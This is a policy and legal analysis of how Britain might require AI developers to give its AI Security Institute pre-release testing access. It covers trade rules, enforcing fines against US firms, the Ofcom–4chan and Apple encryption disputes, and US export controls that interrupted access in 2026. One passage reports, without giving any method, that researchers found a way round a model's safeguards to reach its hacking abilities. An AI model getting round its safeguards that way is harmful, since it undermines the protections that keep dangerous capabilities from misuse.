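Even if developers kept selling in Britain, they might cooperate less with AISI. Officials fear that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American models, according to Constantin's account of Reynolds's remarks. ITPro reports that Narayan has called that access "really, really unique". Early access is meant to provide warnings such as AISI's recent finding that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

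Under a market-access condition, a developer's lawyers might advise it to submit the model just before the British launch and to provide only what the Act requires. Britain could gain a legal right to test but end up with less useful testing. This is a stronger objection to the condition than the fear that Britain would lose the products.

Supporters of a duty reasonably reply that there is little worth protecting in an arrangement the companies can end at any time. Oliritchie argues that if engineers thought a plane had a one-in-five chance of crashing, the state would regulate its design and not just its use. Metreweli, the head of MI6, has also compared AI testing with safety checks on aircraft and medicines, though she did not ask for a law.

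The comparison explains why a government might insist on testing, but it doesn't show that a small market can get that testing early. Drug companies often apply for approval in their largest markets first, so patients in smaller countries wait. Britain could reduce that risk by rewarding early access. If a developer had let AISI test a model for several weeks before launch, the regulator could treat the condition as met on launch day. Companies that already cooperate would then have little new to do. A developer that refused would have to wait the full 30 days.

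### Trade rules

Trade law would probably allow a carefully drafted condition. The main treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A country must treat foreign companies no less favourably than its own in sectors it has opened to them, and it must generally treat all WTO members equally. Britain has opened computer services widely, and selling access to a model over the internet probably counts as a computer service.

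A testing condition that covered every frontier model, including those Google DeepMind builds in London, would formally treat developers equally. The United States could still complain that nearly all the companies affected were American. That argument would be fairly weak while Britain had few competing developers to favour, but much stronger if Parliament set the threshold just high enough to spare a British company, or if AISI tested British models first.

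A long ban would also be riskier than a short one. In Antigua's case against American restrictions on online gambling, the WTO's appeal judges ruled in 2005 that a complete ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero, which broke an American promise to open the market. A testing condition is different because any developer can meet it. But if the regulator had no deadline and kept a model off the market for a year, the condition would begin to resemble a ban.

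Britain could then rely on the treaty's exceptions for public order, human life and health, and essential security. In the gambling case, the judges accepted that the American bans served to protect public morals and public order, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races. Britain would face the same problem under the first two exceptions if it exempted its own developers.

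Other treaties contain narrower limits. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in 2024, restricts when members can demand software source code as a condition of sale or require foreign service companies to open a local office. The United States isn't a member, so it could not invoke the agreement on behalf of OpenAI or Anthropic, but Japan could do so for a Japanese developer. Britain could more easily defend a rule that required developers to appoint a representative without opening an office, or a test that used remote access to the model and left the code with its owner.

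Britain has more reason to expect a tariff threat than a WTO complaint. Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1bn in July under its digital markets law. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that Washington might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

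## Could a British testing order be enforced against a company in the United States?

The United States could impose tariffs in response to a British testing requirement. A developer could also ignore a testing order and wait to see what Britain did.

If the regulator ordered a Californian developer to give AISI three weeks' access to a new model and the developer didn't reply, the regulator would have to show that it had delivered the order, impose a penalty, and look for property in Britain that could cover it. It would have a good chance of collecting from a company with a large British business. If the property in Britain wasn't enough, the regulator would have to ask an American court to collect the rest, and the court would almost certainly refuse.

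### From an ignored order to a British debt

Formal delivery, which lawyers call service, is easy to arrange under British law. Parliament could let the regulator email the order to the developer or hand it to the developer's UK representative or subsidiary. An American court might still ask whether the company had proper notice. The treaties between the two countries don't clearly settle that question, because the Hague Service Convention covers court papers in civil or commercial matters, the mutual legal assistance treaty covers crime, and an order to submit a product for testing doesn't obviously fall under either.

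The regulator would then issue a provisional decision, consider any reply and impose a fine, perhaps with a further sum for each day of delay. A large developer would probably contest this in Britain. Ian Cheshire, the chair of Ofcom, told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that Meta had sued the regulator three times. Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week as one of two lawyers facing 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. Such cases are slow and expensive, but a company that goes to court in London evidently cares about the ruling.

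If the developer neither paid nor appealed, the regulator could ask a British court to turn the fine into a judgment debt. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, describes recovery as relatively straightforward when the company has British assets, because bailiffs can seize them. The regulator can also collect money that customers owe the company. If a British bank owes the developer £10m for using its model, a court can order the bank to pay the regulator instead.

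This works only if the bank owes the money to the company that the regulator fined. British customers may contract with an Irish affiliate, and a London subsidiary may own the bank account. English courts treat each company in a group as a separate person and rarely make one pay another's debts. The regulator could pursue the parent's shares in the subsidiary, but these may be worth little if the subsidiary only employs researchers. A testing Act should therefore make companies in the group jointly liable for the fine, as the Online Safety Act allows in some cases.

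Britain could collect the fine and still not get its test. A British court could order the developer to give access and punish disobedience as contempt, so a director visiting London might worry about being punished there. But Britain would struggle to extradite a director from the United States, because the extradition treaty requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and refusing a British test isn't a crime in the United States.

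### Why American courts refuse foreign fines

Chief Justice John Marshall stated the American rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." A fine is an exercise of a state's power over those it governs, so an American court that collected one for Britain would be using American power to enforce British policy. Private judgments are different because they settle what one party owes another, and a debtor shouldn't escape a debt by crossing a border. British courts make the same distinction and won't collect American fines either.

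Whether a payment is a penalty depends on its purpose, whatever it is called. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), New York law had made a director personally liable for his company's debts because he had signed a false certificate. Maryland's courts considered this a penalty and refused to enforce a creditor's judgment against him. The US Supreme Court held that the law was not penal in the international sense, because it gave a private creditor a remedy rather than punishing an offence against the public.

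Most states have since adopted a uniform law on foreign money judgments that excludes taxes, fines and other penalties. The law doesn't require judges to enforce a foreign fine, but it doesn't forbid them to do so on some other basis. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California held that a French award of €2m over photographs of Picasso's works was not a penalty because the money went to the copyright owner, even though the French court had imposed it for disobeying an order. In 2020 Nevada's highest court enforced an order that a Canadian securities regulator had obtained against a man who had defrauded investors. The regulator asked only for the money he had raised from them, which it could return, and not for the separate fine.

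A foreign regulator can sometimes win in an American court, but the court would be unlikely to enforce a British fine for breaching a testing order. The fine would go to the UK Treasury and deter disobedience, and there would be no victim to compensate. Calling it a civil penalty wouldn't change that. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention wouldn't help either, because it excludes administrative matters and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

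An American court could help in a more limited way. A federal statute lets judges order a person or company in their district to produce documents for use before a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the statute could cover evidence for a European Commission competition investigation, but left judges to decide whether to grant such requests. A British regulator might obtain test records this way, but would be much less likely to get weeks of access to a running model. A judge could also refuse a request that would expose trade secrets.

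Britain would have a better chance of enforcing a contract, though a developer could decline to sign one. If a developer promised access in a written agreement with the British government and accepted arbitration, American courts would normally enforce an award against it under the New York Convention. It would be hard to decide the size of the award, because Britain's loss from a missed test is difficult to measure. A fixed sum far above any plausible loss would again look like a fine.

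### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom's dispute with 4chan is the closest test so far. 4chan is an anonymous message board incorporated in Delaware. Ofcom relied on the site's claim to advertisers that it had more than 20 million visitors a month, over 7% of them British. But the company has no staff, servers or operations outside the United States, according to the complaint summarised in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

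On 14 April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's written assessment of the risk from illegal content. 4chan did not answer, and Ofcom opened an investigation on 10 June, as its *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records. On 13 October Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for ignoring that request and a second one about its worldwide revenue. A penalty of £100 a day then accrued until it reached the £6,000 maximum.

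The larger fines followed on 19 March 2026, when Ofcom imposed £450,000 for failing to keep children from pornography with age checks, £50,000 for failing to assess the risk from illegal content, and £20,000 for missing terms of service. It also set penalties totalling £800 a day if 4chan hadn't complied by 2 April, which could run until 1 June and add £48,000. When Ofcom demanded the £520,000 again in July, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster (Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*).

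4chan and Lolcow, the company behind the forum Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in an American court in Washington on 27 August 2025. Covington (2025), a law firm, says they asked the court to declare, in effect, that the Online Safety Act was unenforceable against them, and sought two permanent injunctions. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech from government interference, and that Ofcom had not served its notices properly.

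Ofcom replied that it was part of the British state and so immune. Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, American courts can't hear civil suits against foreign governments and their agencies unless an exception applies. The forums relied on the exception for commercial activity. Judge Rudolph Contreras held that sending statutory demands and fining people is regulation, not something a private business does, and dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026.

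Contreras wrote that the forums had used American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He did not decide the free speech arguments or whether an American court would enforce the fines. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, notes that both issues could return if Ofcom tried to collect the fines.

The judge also indicated that the shield would probably work. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes his remarks that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and need not enforce penal judgments even when they are constitutional. For the first point, Contreras cited a 1995 decision in which a Washington court refused to enforce a British libel judgment. His remarks weren't needed to decide the case and aren't binding, but they closely follow older law.

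A British regulator can't easily be sued in America for sending an order, and this would also apply to testing orders. But it has no obvious way to collect a fine there. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told MPs on 20 October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it couldn't recover the money. This is more an admission that Ofcom may lose in some countries than an admission of defeat, which is what Byrne calls it, though 4chan is plainly the sort of company Dawes had in mind.

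Griffiths reports that Ofcom has issued 31 fines to 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, totalling more than £7m. By October 2026 only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Of the other nine, four had blocked British users and three were carrying on unchanged, according to a Guido Fawkes report reproduced in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026).

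But Ofcom started with small, high-risk sites, most of them overseas, and expects larger firms to be more likely to pay. Byrne's own numbers also weaken his case. By his count, roughly 200 American platforms received orders from Ofcom and only four refused, all of them his clients. Some of the others may have ignored the orders without saying so, but open defiance seems to be rare among companies that have something to lose in Britain.

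Ofcom can't ask a court to block a site merely because its owner hasn't paid a fine. The site must still be breaching its other duties, so a company can block British users, leave the fine unpaid and perhaps return later. Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom seek blocking orders for non-payment alone. A testing Act could avoid this gap by making payment of outstanding fines a condition of supplying any model in Britain.

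### Apple's encrypted storage

Apple has shops, staff and millions of customers in Britain, so its dispute with the Home Office is closer to what a frontier developer would face. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of Apple's iCloud storage. Apple normally keeps keys that can decrypt a customer's backups and photographs. With the feature on, only the customer's devices hold the keys to most of the data, so Apple can't read it even when it receives a warrant.

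The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The notice can bind companies outside the United Kingdom, and ministers normally keep it secret. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Apple had received one. That month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud, in Britain. In *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, Martin (2026) writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing it. Apple also challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Privacy International and Liberty brought a separate claim in March.

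The American government intervened almost at once. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review and expressed "grave concern", and Trump compared the demand to something you hear about in China. The Financial Times reported that the first notice had sought access to Americans' data as well as Britons'. Martin points out that this appears to contradict an agreement that bars each country from intentionally targeting the other's citizens.

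In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But Britain later issued a second notice, reportedly limited to British users, and Apple went back to the tribunal to challenge it, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026).

For almost two years the government refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the government's argument that confirmation would damage national security, and confirmed that Apple had received a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, call this the first time a court has publicly confirmed such a notice against the government's wishes. The judges did not publish the notice's contents or rule on whether it was lawful.

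Apple questions whether ministers can use the 2016 Act to regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than its aim requires. The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police, according to a statement quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The two sides are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (anoni.net community, 2026). On 21 November, new British users still couldn't turn on the security feature in dispute, while people elsewhere could.

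Britain did not need an American court to make Apple respond to its order. Apple stayed in the country, gave its British customers a less secure product, and argued its case before a British tribunal. American pressure then seems to have led Britain to drop the part of the demand that applied outside Britain.

### What carries over to AI testing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much more like Apple than 4chan. They have researchers in London, British business customers and, in some cases, contracts or agreements with the British government. They also want to sell to banks and hospitals, whose lawyers would be reluctant to approve a contract with a company openly breaching a British order. The lost sales could cost a developer more than the fine. A small American developer with no British office and few British customers would be in 4chan's position.

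However, a developer could comply with a British testing law by keeping its newest model out of Britain and continuing to sell the old one there, much as Apple withdrew its encryption feature from Britain. The developer would owe no fine, and AISI would not see the new model.

Britain also couldn't limit a testing order to British users, as it reportedly did with its notice to Apple. Apple could treat British accounts differently, but a developer normally trains one model for everyone, so testing the British version would also test the American one. The American complaint ought to be weaker in one respect, however. The first notice to Apple might have made Americans' data less secure, while a test leaves the product unchanged, so the complaint would be about secrets and delay.

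#### Free speech

Developers would probably still raise the First Amendment. It doesn't restrict the British government, so it would be no defence in a British court, but it would matter if Britain asked an American court for help. A developer could make at least three arguments there: that a model's answers are speech, that an order to write safety reports compels the company to speak, and that a ban on release until a test is finished restrains speech in advance.

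American court rulings give developers some support for a free-speech objection. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, because the reports forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. Developers could raise the same objection to a demand for their views on political bias or misinformation. Testing whether a model can break into a practice network looks much more like inspecting a product. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, so even the objection to demands for a developer's views is unsettled.

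A British testing order limited to cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control would therefore face a weaker constitutional objection than Ofcom's demands on 4chan. But an American judge could still refuse to enforce the fine because it is a penalty, without considering free speech.

#### Trade secrets

The objection about trade secrets is more serious in practice, but it doesn't justify disobeying the order. Regulators in both countries routinely see drug formulas and other confidential data, and a company keeps its legal protection when it gives such information to an official who must keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court accepted that a company which submitted pesticide data, knowing how the government might use it, couldn't later complain about that use, because it had chosen to accept the terms in return for permission to sell.

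Legal protection would do little for a developer if someone stole its model weights. The developer could reasonably object that a British agency doesn't need a copy when it can test the model remotely, and a British court would take that objection seriously when deciding whether the order was proportionate. Remote access, strict limits on who sees the results and criminal penalties for leaks would address most of the objection. Demanding the weights would make an American political response more likely.

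### Washington's response to foreign digital rules

Trump set out the policy in a memorandum of 21 February 2025 on foreign "extortion" of American companies. He told officials to consider tariffs and other responses to foreign taxes, fines and rules that discriminate against American companies, burden them disproportionately, or transfer their money or intellectual property abroad. He also told them to look again at the digital services taxes of countries including Britain, and to examine British and EU rules on online speech. A duty to hand over model weights would closely fit the description of rules that transfer intellectual property abroad. But the memorandum instructed officials and did not itself impose any penalty.

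The main legal tool it mentions is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate unfair foreign practices and impose tariffs in response. In June 2021 Washington announced Section 301 tariffs of 25% on about $887m of British goods over the UK's digital services tax, but suspended them immediately to allow negotiations and dropped them that November. Section 301 became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs didn't authorise them. As of early December 2026, Washington does not appear to have imposed a Section 301 tariff over Britain's online safety or AI policies.

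An investigation takes time and must concern a stated practice, so Britain would have some warning and a chance to change its policy. A British testing duty would also be easier to defend than the digital services tax, because it would raise no revenue. That may not help much if the White House wants a concession on something else.

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, warned a group of technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy foreign governments might break American consumer law. He mentioned the Online Safety Act and Britain's demands for access to encrypted data. A carefully run test shouldn't weaken anyone's security, but a developer that lost its model weights through AISI might face questions from American regulators.

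In December 2025 the State Department sanctioned five individual Europeans, barring them from the United States over what it called censorship of Americans. Two of them ran British-based campaign groups. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that a federal judge has since temporarily blocked a State Department policy on censorship because a coalition of researchers was likely to show that it unlawfully targeted protected views. American courts can restrain this kind of retaliation as well as refuse to enforce British fines.

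The GRANITE Act is before both chambers of Congress, and the HOMEFRONT Act is before the House of Representatives. According to Byrne, who campaigns for the GRANITE Act, either bill would strip foreign "censors" of their immunity and let Americans sue them in federal court. This would reverse the result in the 4chan case. Whether a testing order counted as censorship would depend on the final wording, and a British ban on releasing an untested model would be more exposed to a lawsuit than a request for access. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

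Legislators in some states, including Wyoming, have proposed their own shield laws. A state can't remove a foreign government's immunity, because federal law governs that. It can bar its courts from enforcing foreign judgments, but that would make little difference to a fine they would already refuse to enforce.

The trade agreements give Washington more direct leverage. The first, in May 2025, lowered American tariffs on a quota of British cars, among other things. The Technology Prosperity Deal followed on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It is a non-binding plan to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, including work between AISI and CAISI. The two governments made its operation depend on progress with the wider trade agreement.

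In December 2025 the United States suspended work on the technology deal. American officials were reportedly frustrated with Britain's positions on trade, including food standards and the digital services tax. The suspension went beyond a threat, though Britain had no legal right to the planned cooperation it lost. It is unclear how much of the work has since resumed. The episode is worrying for AISI because a dispute unrelated to AI testing led the United States to suspend a deal covering AISI's cooperation with its American counterpart.

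## Could Washington stop American companies from giving Britain access?

American developers could still send their models to AISI after Washington suspended the technology deal in December 2025. Nine months later the White House asked them to stop. The request was not binding, but in June the Commerce Department had issued a binding order against sharing two models with foreigners. A developer under a similar order could not comply with a British testing law without breaking US law.

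### The September 2026 hold

On 9 September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, which it had never done before. An explanation followed on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

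A senior American official, whom Politico did not name, said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This makes some sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because American agencies would get time to fix flaws in their own software. It is a weaker reason for keeping the model from AISI, which belongs to a close ally and shares what it learns with Washington. The official also said this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy was either recent or loosely applied, since Anthropic had always included AISI before.

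None of the reports identifies a legal basis for the hold, and there may not have been one. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) says the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models. But The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carries Reuters' account of the same Telegraph story, describes a request. Politico also described it as a request.

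Anthropic appears to have complied. It announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including some abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. OpenAI declined to comment, and it is unclear whether it held anything back. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to three models the companies launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Those models were already out when Politico published its story, so AISI could presumably have tested them through ordinary accounts, but it would have lost early access and any version without safeguards.

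On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher's summary credits lobbying by Narayan and says AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The September reports had not mentioned Google DeepMind, so the hold may have been wider than they suggested. The Cabinet Office confirmed the next day that AISI was evaluating the latest models, but neither government has published the terms. AISI may still have to wait for American agencies to finish their tests, and nothing public prevents the White House from making the same request about the next model.

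AISI had been without access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 32 days before the reversal, since 9 September or earlier. The 17 days usually given for the hold is only the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories.

### The June export order

The government had already gone much further with Anthropic that summer. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new regulation normally needs. This one required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

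Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the order to reports that researchers had found a way round the safeguards and could use the models' full hacking abilities. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls. During the 18 days the controls were in force, AISI counted as a foreign person like any other, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let it test either model.

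Informal requests continued alongside the formal order. In late June the Office of the National Cyber Director and another White House office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), another law firm's analysis, questions how voluntary the government's review of new models can be after the order against Anthropic. A developer that declined a request in September would have known that the Commerce Department could respond with a formal order.

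### What American export law covers

The June letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations made under it. These cover physical goods and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. To block AISI's testing, the Commerce Department would have to show that the model is controlled technology and that giving a tester access to it counts as an export.

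Washington's case for blocking access is strongest for model weights, because a developer that sends a copy to London has sent the working model abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June order, accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. The regulations also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Giving the weights to a British tester at AISI's San Francisco office would therefore require the same permission as sending them to a colleague in London.

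The law on remote queries is much less favourable to the government. A tester who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown points out that the department still has on its website its opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access and would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

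The government's best reply is distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. If that lets a foreign laboratory copy the model's abilities, remote access starts to resemble a transfer. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the rule on deemed exports does not cover the finished program. The distillation argument is weaker still against AISI, whose testers aren't trying to build a competing model.

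Under a different theory, which the essay attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, an individual answer might count as technology if it contains information needed to make something that export law controls. This theory could cause AISI more trouble. Most users would seldom receive such an answer, but AISI's testers deliberately try to get them, and a version of the model without safeguards is more likely to provide them. A remote test of whether a model can design a pathogen could therefore be easier to restrict than an ordinary conversation with it. But the June order covered the models as a whole and did not rely on particular answers.

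In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the control list. The rule left out published weights, and an exception for close allies, including Britain, would have allowed many transfers. The Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as gone, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, a developer now seems to need no general licence to send weights to AISI, although another "is informed" letter could change that within hours.

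The export regulations also have an exception for sending many kinds of items to the agencies of friendly governments. This might cover AISI, but the department can suspend it without notice.

### Emergency powers and secrecy

The president could instead use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat from abroad, and the government can then block dealings in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury has used these powers to stop American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, so remote access would be less of an obstacle than under export law. But the Act does not let the president restrict "informational materials", and a developer could argue that a model's answers qualify. Using sanctions powers to keep a model from British safety testers would also be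 an extraordinary way to treat an ally.

Classification has a narrower effect, because the US government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It could make the results of its own tests secret, and a developer's employees who had seen those results under a security clearance could not repeat them to AISI. It can't normally classify a model that a company built with its own money. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which American law restricts even when a private company produces it. Britain and the United States exchange nuclear weapons information under a 1958 defence agreement, so the two governments would probably need to arrange any AISI test in that field.

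The table shows how these powers would apply to each kind of access.

| What AISI wants | Export controls | Emergency powers | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries to the ordinary model | Disputed, though the June letter covered them | Possibly, unless the answers are informational materials | No |
| Remote queries to a version without safeguards | Disputed, with a stronger case over dangerous answers | Possibly, with the same exception | Only for nuclear weapons information |
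| A copy of the weights | Yes, if the department requires a licence | Probably | Not normally |
| The developer's technical documents | Probably, if they explain how to build the model | Possibly, unless they are informational materials | Only for secret government or nuclear information |
| Results of American government tests | Only if they contain controlled technology | The government could simply keep them | Yes |

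A British duty that relied on remote access would therefore give Washington the weakest legal grounds for objecting. A US order may still interrupt that access in the short term. Anthropic obeyed the June order at once. A customer with employees in Canada, rather than Anthropic, challenged the order in court, and the department withdrew its controls a week later.

### When British law orders what American law forbids

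If a British regulator ordered a developer to give AISI access to a new model and the US Commerce Department forbade it, nearly every developer would obey Washington. Defying the British order would risk a fine, while following it could expose the company and the employees responsible to prosecution in the United States, where a deliberate export offence carries up to 20 years in prison.

English courts can order a party to disclose documents even when foreign law prohibits it. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2019), an Iranian bank was suing the British government for losses caused by sanctions. The Treasury wanted documents naming the bank's customers, and the bank replied that disclosing them would be a crime under Iranian secrecy law. The Court of Appeal upheld an order that the bank produce the documents under confidentiality restrictions. It held that a judge must weigh the actual risk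 of prosecution abroad against the importance of the documents to a fair trial, and can reduce the risk by limiting who sees them.

The judges also thought comity should work in both directions. If an English court had forced the bank to disclose the documents, the Iranian authorities could reasonably take that into account when deciding whether to prosecute the bank. American courts should not find this approach shocking, since they also order companies to produce evidence that foreign law forbids them to disclose.

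An American developer would have a better excuse than Bank Mellat. The United States regularly prosecutes export offences, so the developer could easily prove the risk of prosecution. Bank Mellat had also started the English case itself, and the Treasury needed the bank's documents to defend itself properly. If a developer challenged a testing order, the court would start with the words of the Act and ask whether the regulator had used its power reasonably. It might well decide that fining a company for obeying its home country's criminal law was disproportionate.

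A mere request, like the September hold, would have given a developer almost no excuse for withholding access from Britain. The developer might argue that it would lose government contracts if it defied the White House, but commercial pressure is a much weaker excuse than a risk of prosecution.

A contract would protect Britain less than a statute would. Under a rule from the 1920 *Ralli Brothers* case, English courts generally won't enforce a contractual promise if keeping it would be illegal in the country where it must be performed. If a developer had promised AISI access that it had to provide from California, an American prohibition could release the developer from the promise.

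#### Writing the excuse into the Act

Parliament could settle most of this in advance by adapting a rule from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 for a testing Act. Under the 2016 Act, what a company abroad can reasonably be expected to do about a British interception warrant depends partly on the law where it is based and whether it could carry out the warrant without breaking that law. With a similar rule for testing, if American law forbade a transfer of weights but allowed remote queries, the developer would still have to let AISI query the model remotely.

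The excuse would need conditions, because a developer that disliked British testing might welcome an American prohibition and could even ask for one. The Act could require the developer to show a binding legal prohibition, apply promptly for a licence, and tell the regulator as much as American law permits. "Is informed" letters are confidential, so the regulator might have to accept a lawyer's certificate without seeing the letter. The excuse should protect the developer from a fine but not let it sell the untested model in Britain. Otherwise, the American government could cancel a British market-access condition by sending one letter.

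#### The pipeline dispute of 1982

Britain has openly defied an American export ban before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign companies that used American technology. Several British firms had already signed contracts. The British government directed four companies to carry out their contracts, using the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets ministers forbid British businesses to comply with some foreign trade measures.

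One of them, John Brown Engineering, shipped its turbines, and the United States responded by cutting off its supply of American oil and gas equipment. The sanctions punished the companies for obeying British law. Washington lifted them in November, after talks with its allies ended the dispute.

The June letter covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it. If the department applied similar terms to Google, it might claim control over what Google DeepMind's researchers in London could show to testers in the same city. Britain would have strong grounds to object, and ministers could consider using the 1980 Act again if the ban harmed British trading interests. The Act would not help with a model whose weights and engineers are all in California, because the people able to provide access would be under American jurisdiction.

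### The Data Access Agreement

Britain and the United States have already resolved one such conflict by agreement. For years, an American law on stored communications prevented companies such as Google and Facebook from giving the content of users' messages to foreign police. Even a British detective investigating a murder in Leeds, with a British suspect and victim, had to ask the US government to obtain the messages, which could take many months.

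Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 to let the government lift the ban for trusted countries through agreements. Britain signed the first one in 2019, and it took effect in October 2022. British authorities can now send an order directly to an American company, which can answer it without breaking American law. British authorities made more than 20,000 requests in roughly the first two years, while American authorities sent only 63 to British companies.

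Under the agreement, an order must concern serious crime and identify a specific account or person, and Britain may not target Americans or anyone in the United States. A company can object, first to the authority that issued the order and then to its own government, which can block the use of the agreement in that case. The United States must get British permission before using British data as evidence in a death penalty case, and Britain must get American permission in some cases that affect free speech.

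The agreement also leaves it to national law to require compliance. It removes the American ban, but a company has to answer a British order only because a British statute requires it. A similar agreement for AI testing would remove an American prohibition without giving AISI the right to demand anything.

An equivalent of the Data Access Agreement for model testing would probably begin with a standing American export authorisation. It would let developers give AISI remote access to models, including versions without safeguards, and send the technical records that testers need. Weights could require separate approval. The Commerce Department could probably issue the authorisation under its existing powers. That would be quicker than passing an Act of Congress, which the Data Access Agreement required, but a later commerce secretary could withdraw the authorisation more easily.

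The agreement would also have to address the reason American officials gave for the September hold. If they want time to protect US systems first, the agreement could give them a fixed head start, perhaps ten days, after which AISI's access would begin automatically. They could extend the head start for a particular model only by giving the British government written reasons. When AISI found a serious flaw in American software, it would have to tell Washington and the software's maker at once. Britain would want the same commitment from CAISI for flaws in British systems.

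American negotiators would probably insist on rules for security clearances, storing any model weights, and sharing results with third countries. They might also ask Britain not to use models supplied for safety testing to gather intelligence or develop cyber weapons. Britain could offer American testers equal access to models developed in London. This would make the agreement more balanced, though Britain would still gain much more because most of the models are American.

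An agreement like this would still depend on political goodwill. Either government can end the Data Access Agreement with a month's notice, and the dispute over Apple's encryption led American politicians to question it. Even so, a month's notice would be much better than 90 minutes. A binding agreement would also give British ministers specific terms to cite, which they appear to have lacked in September.

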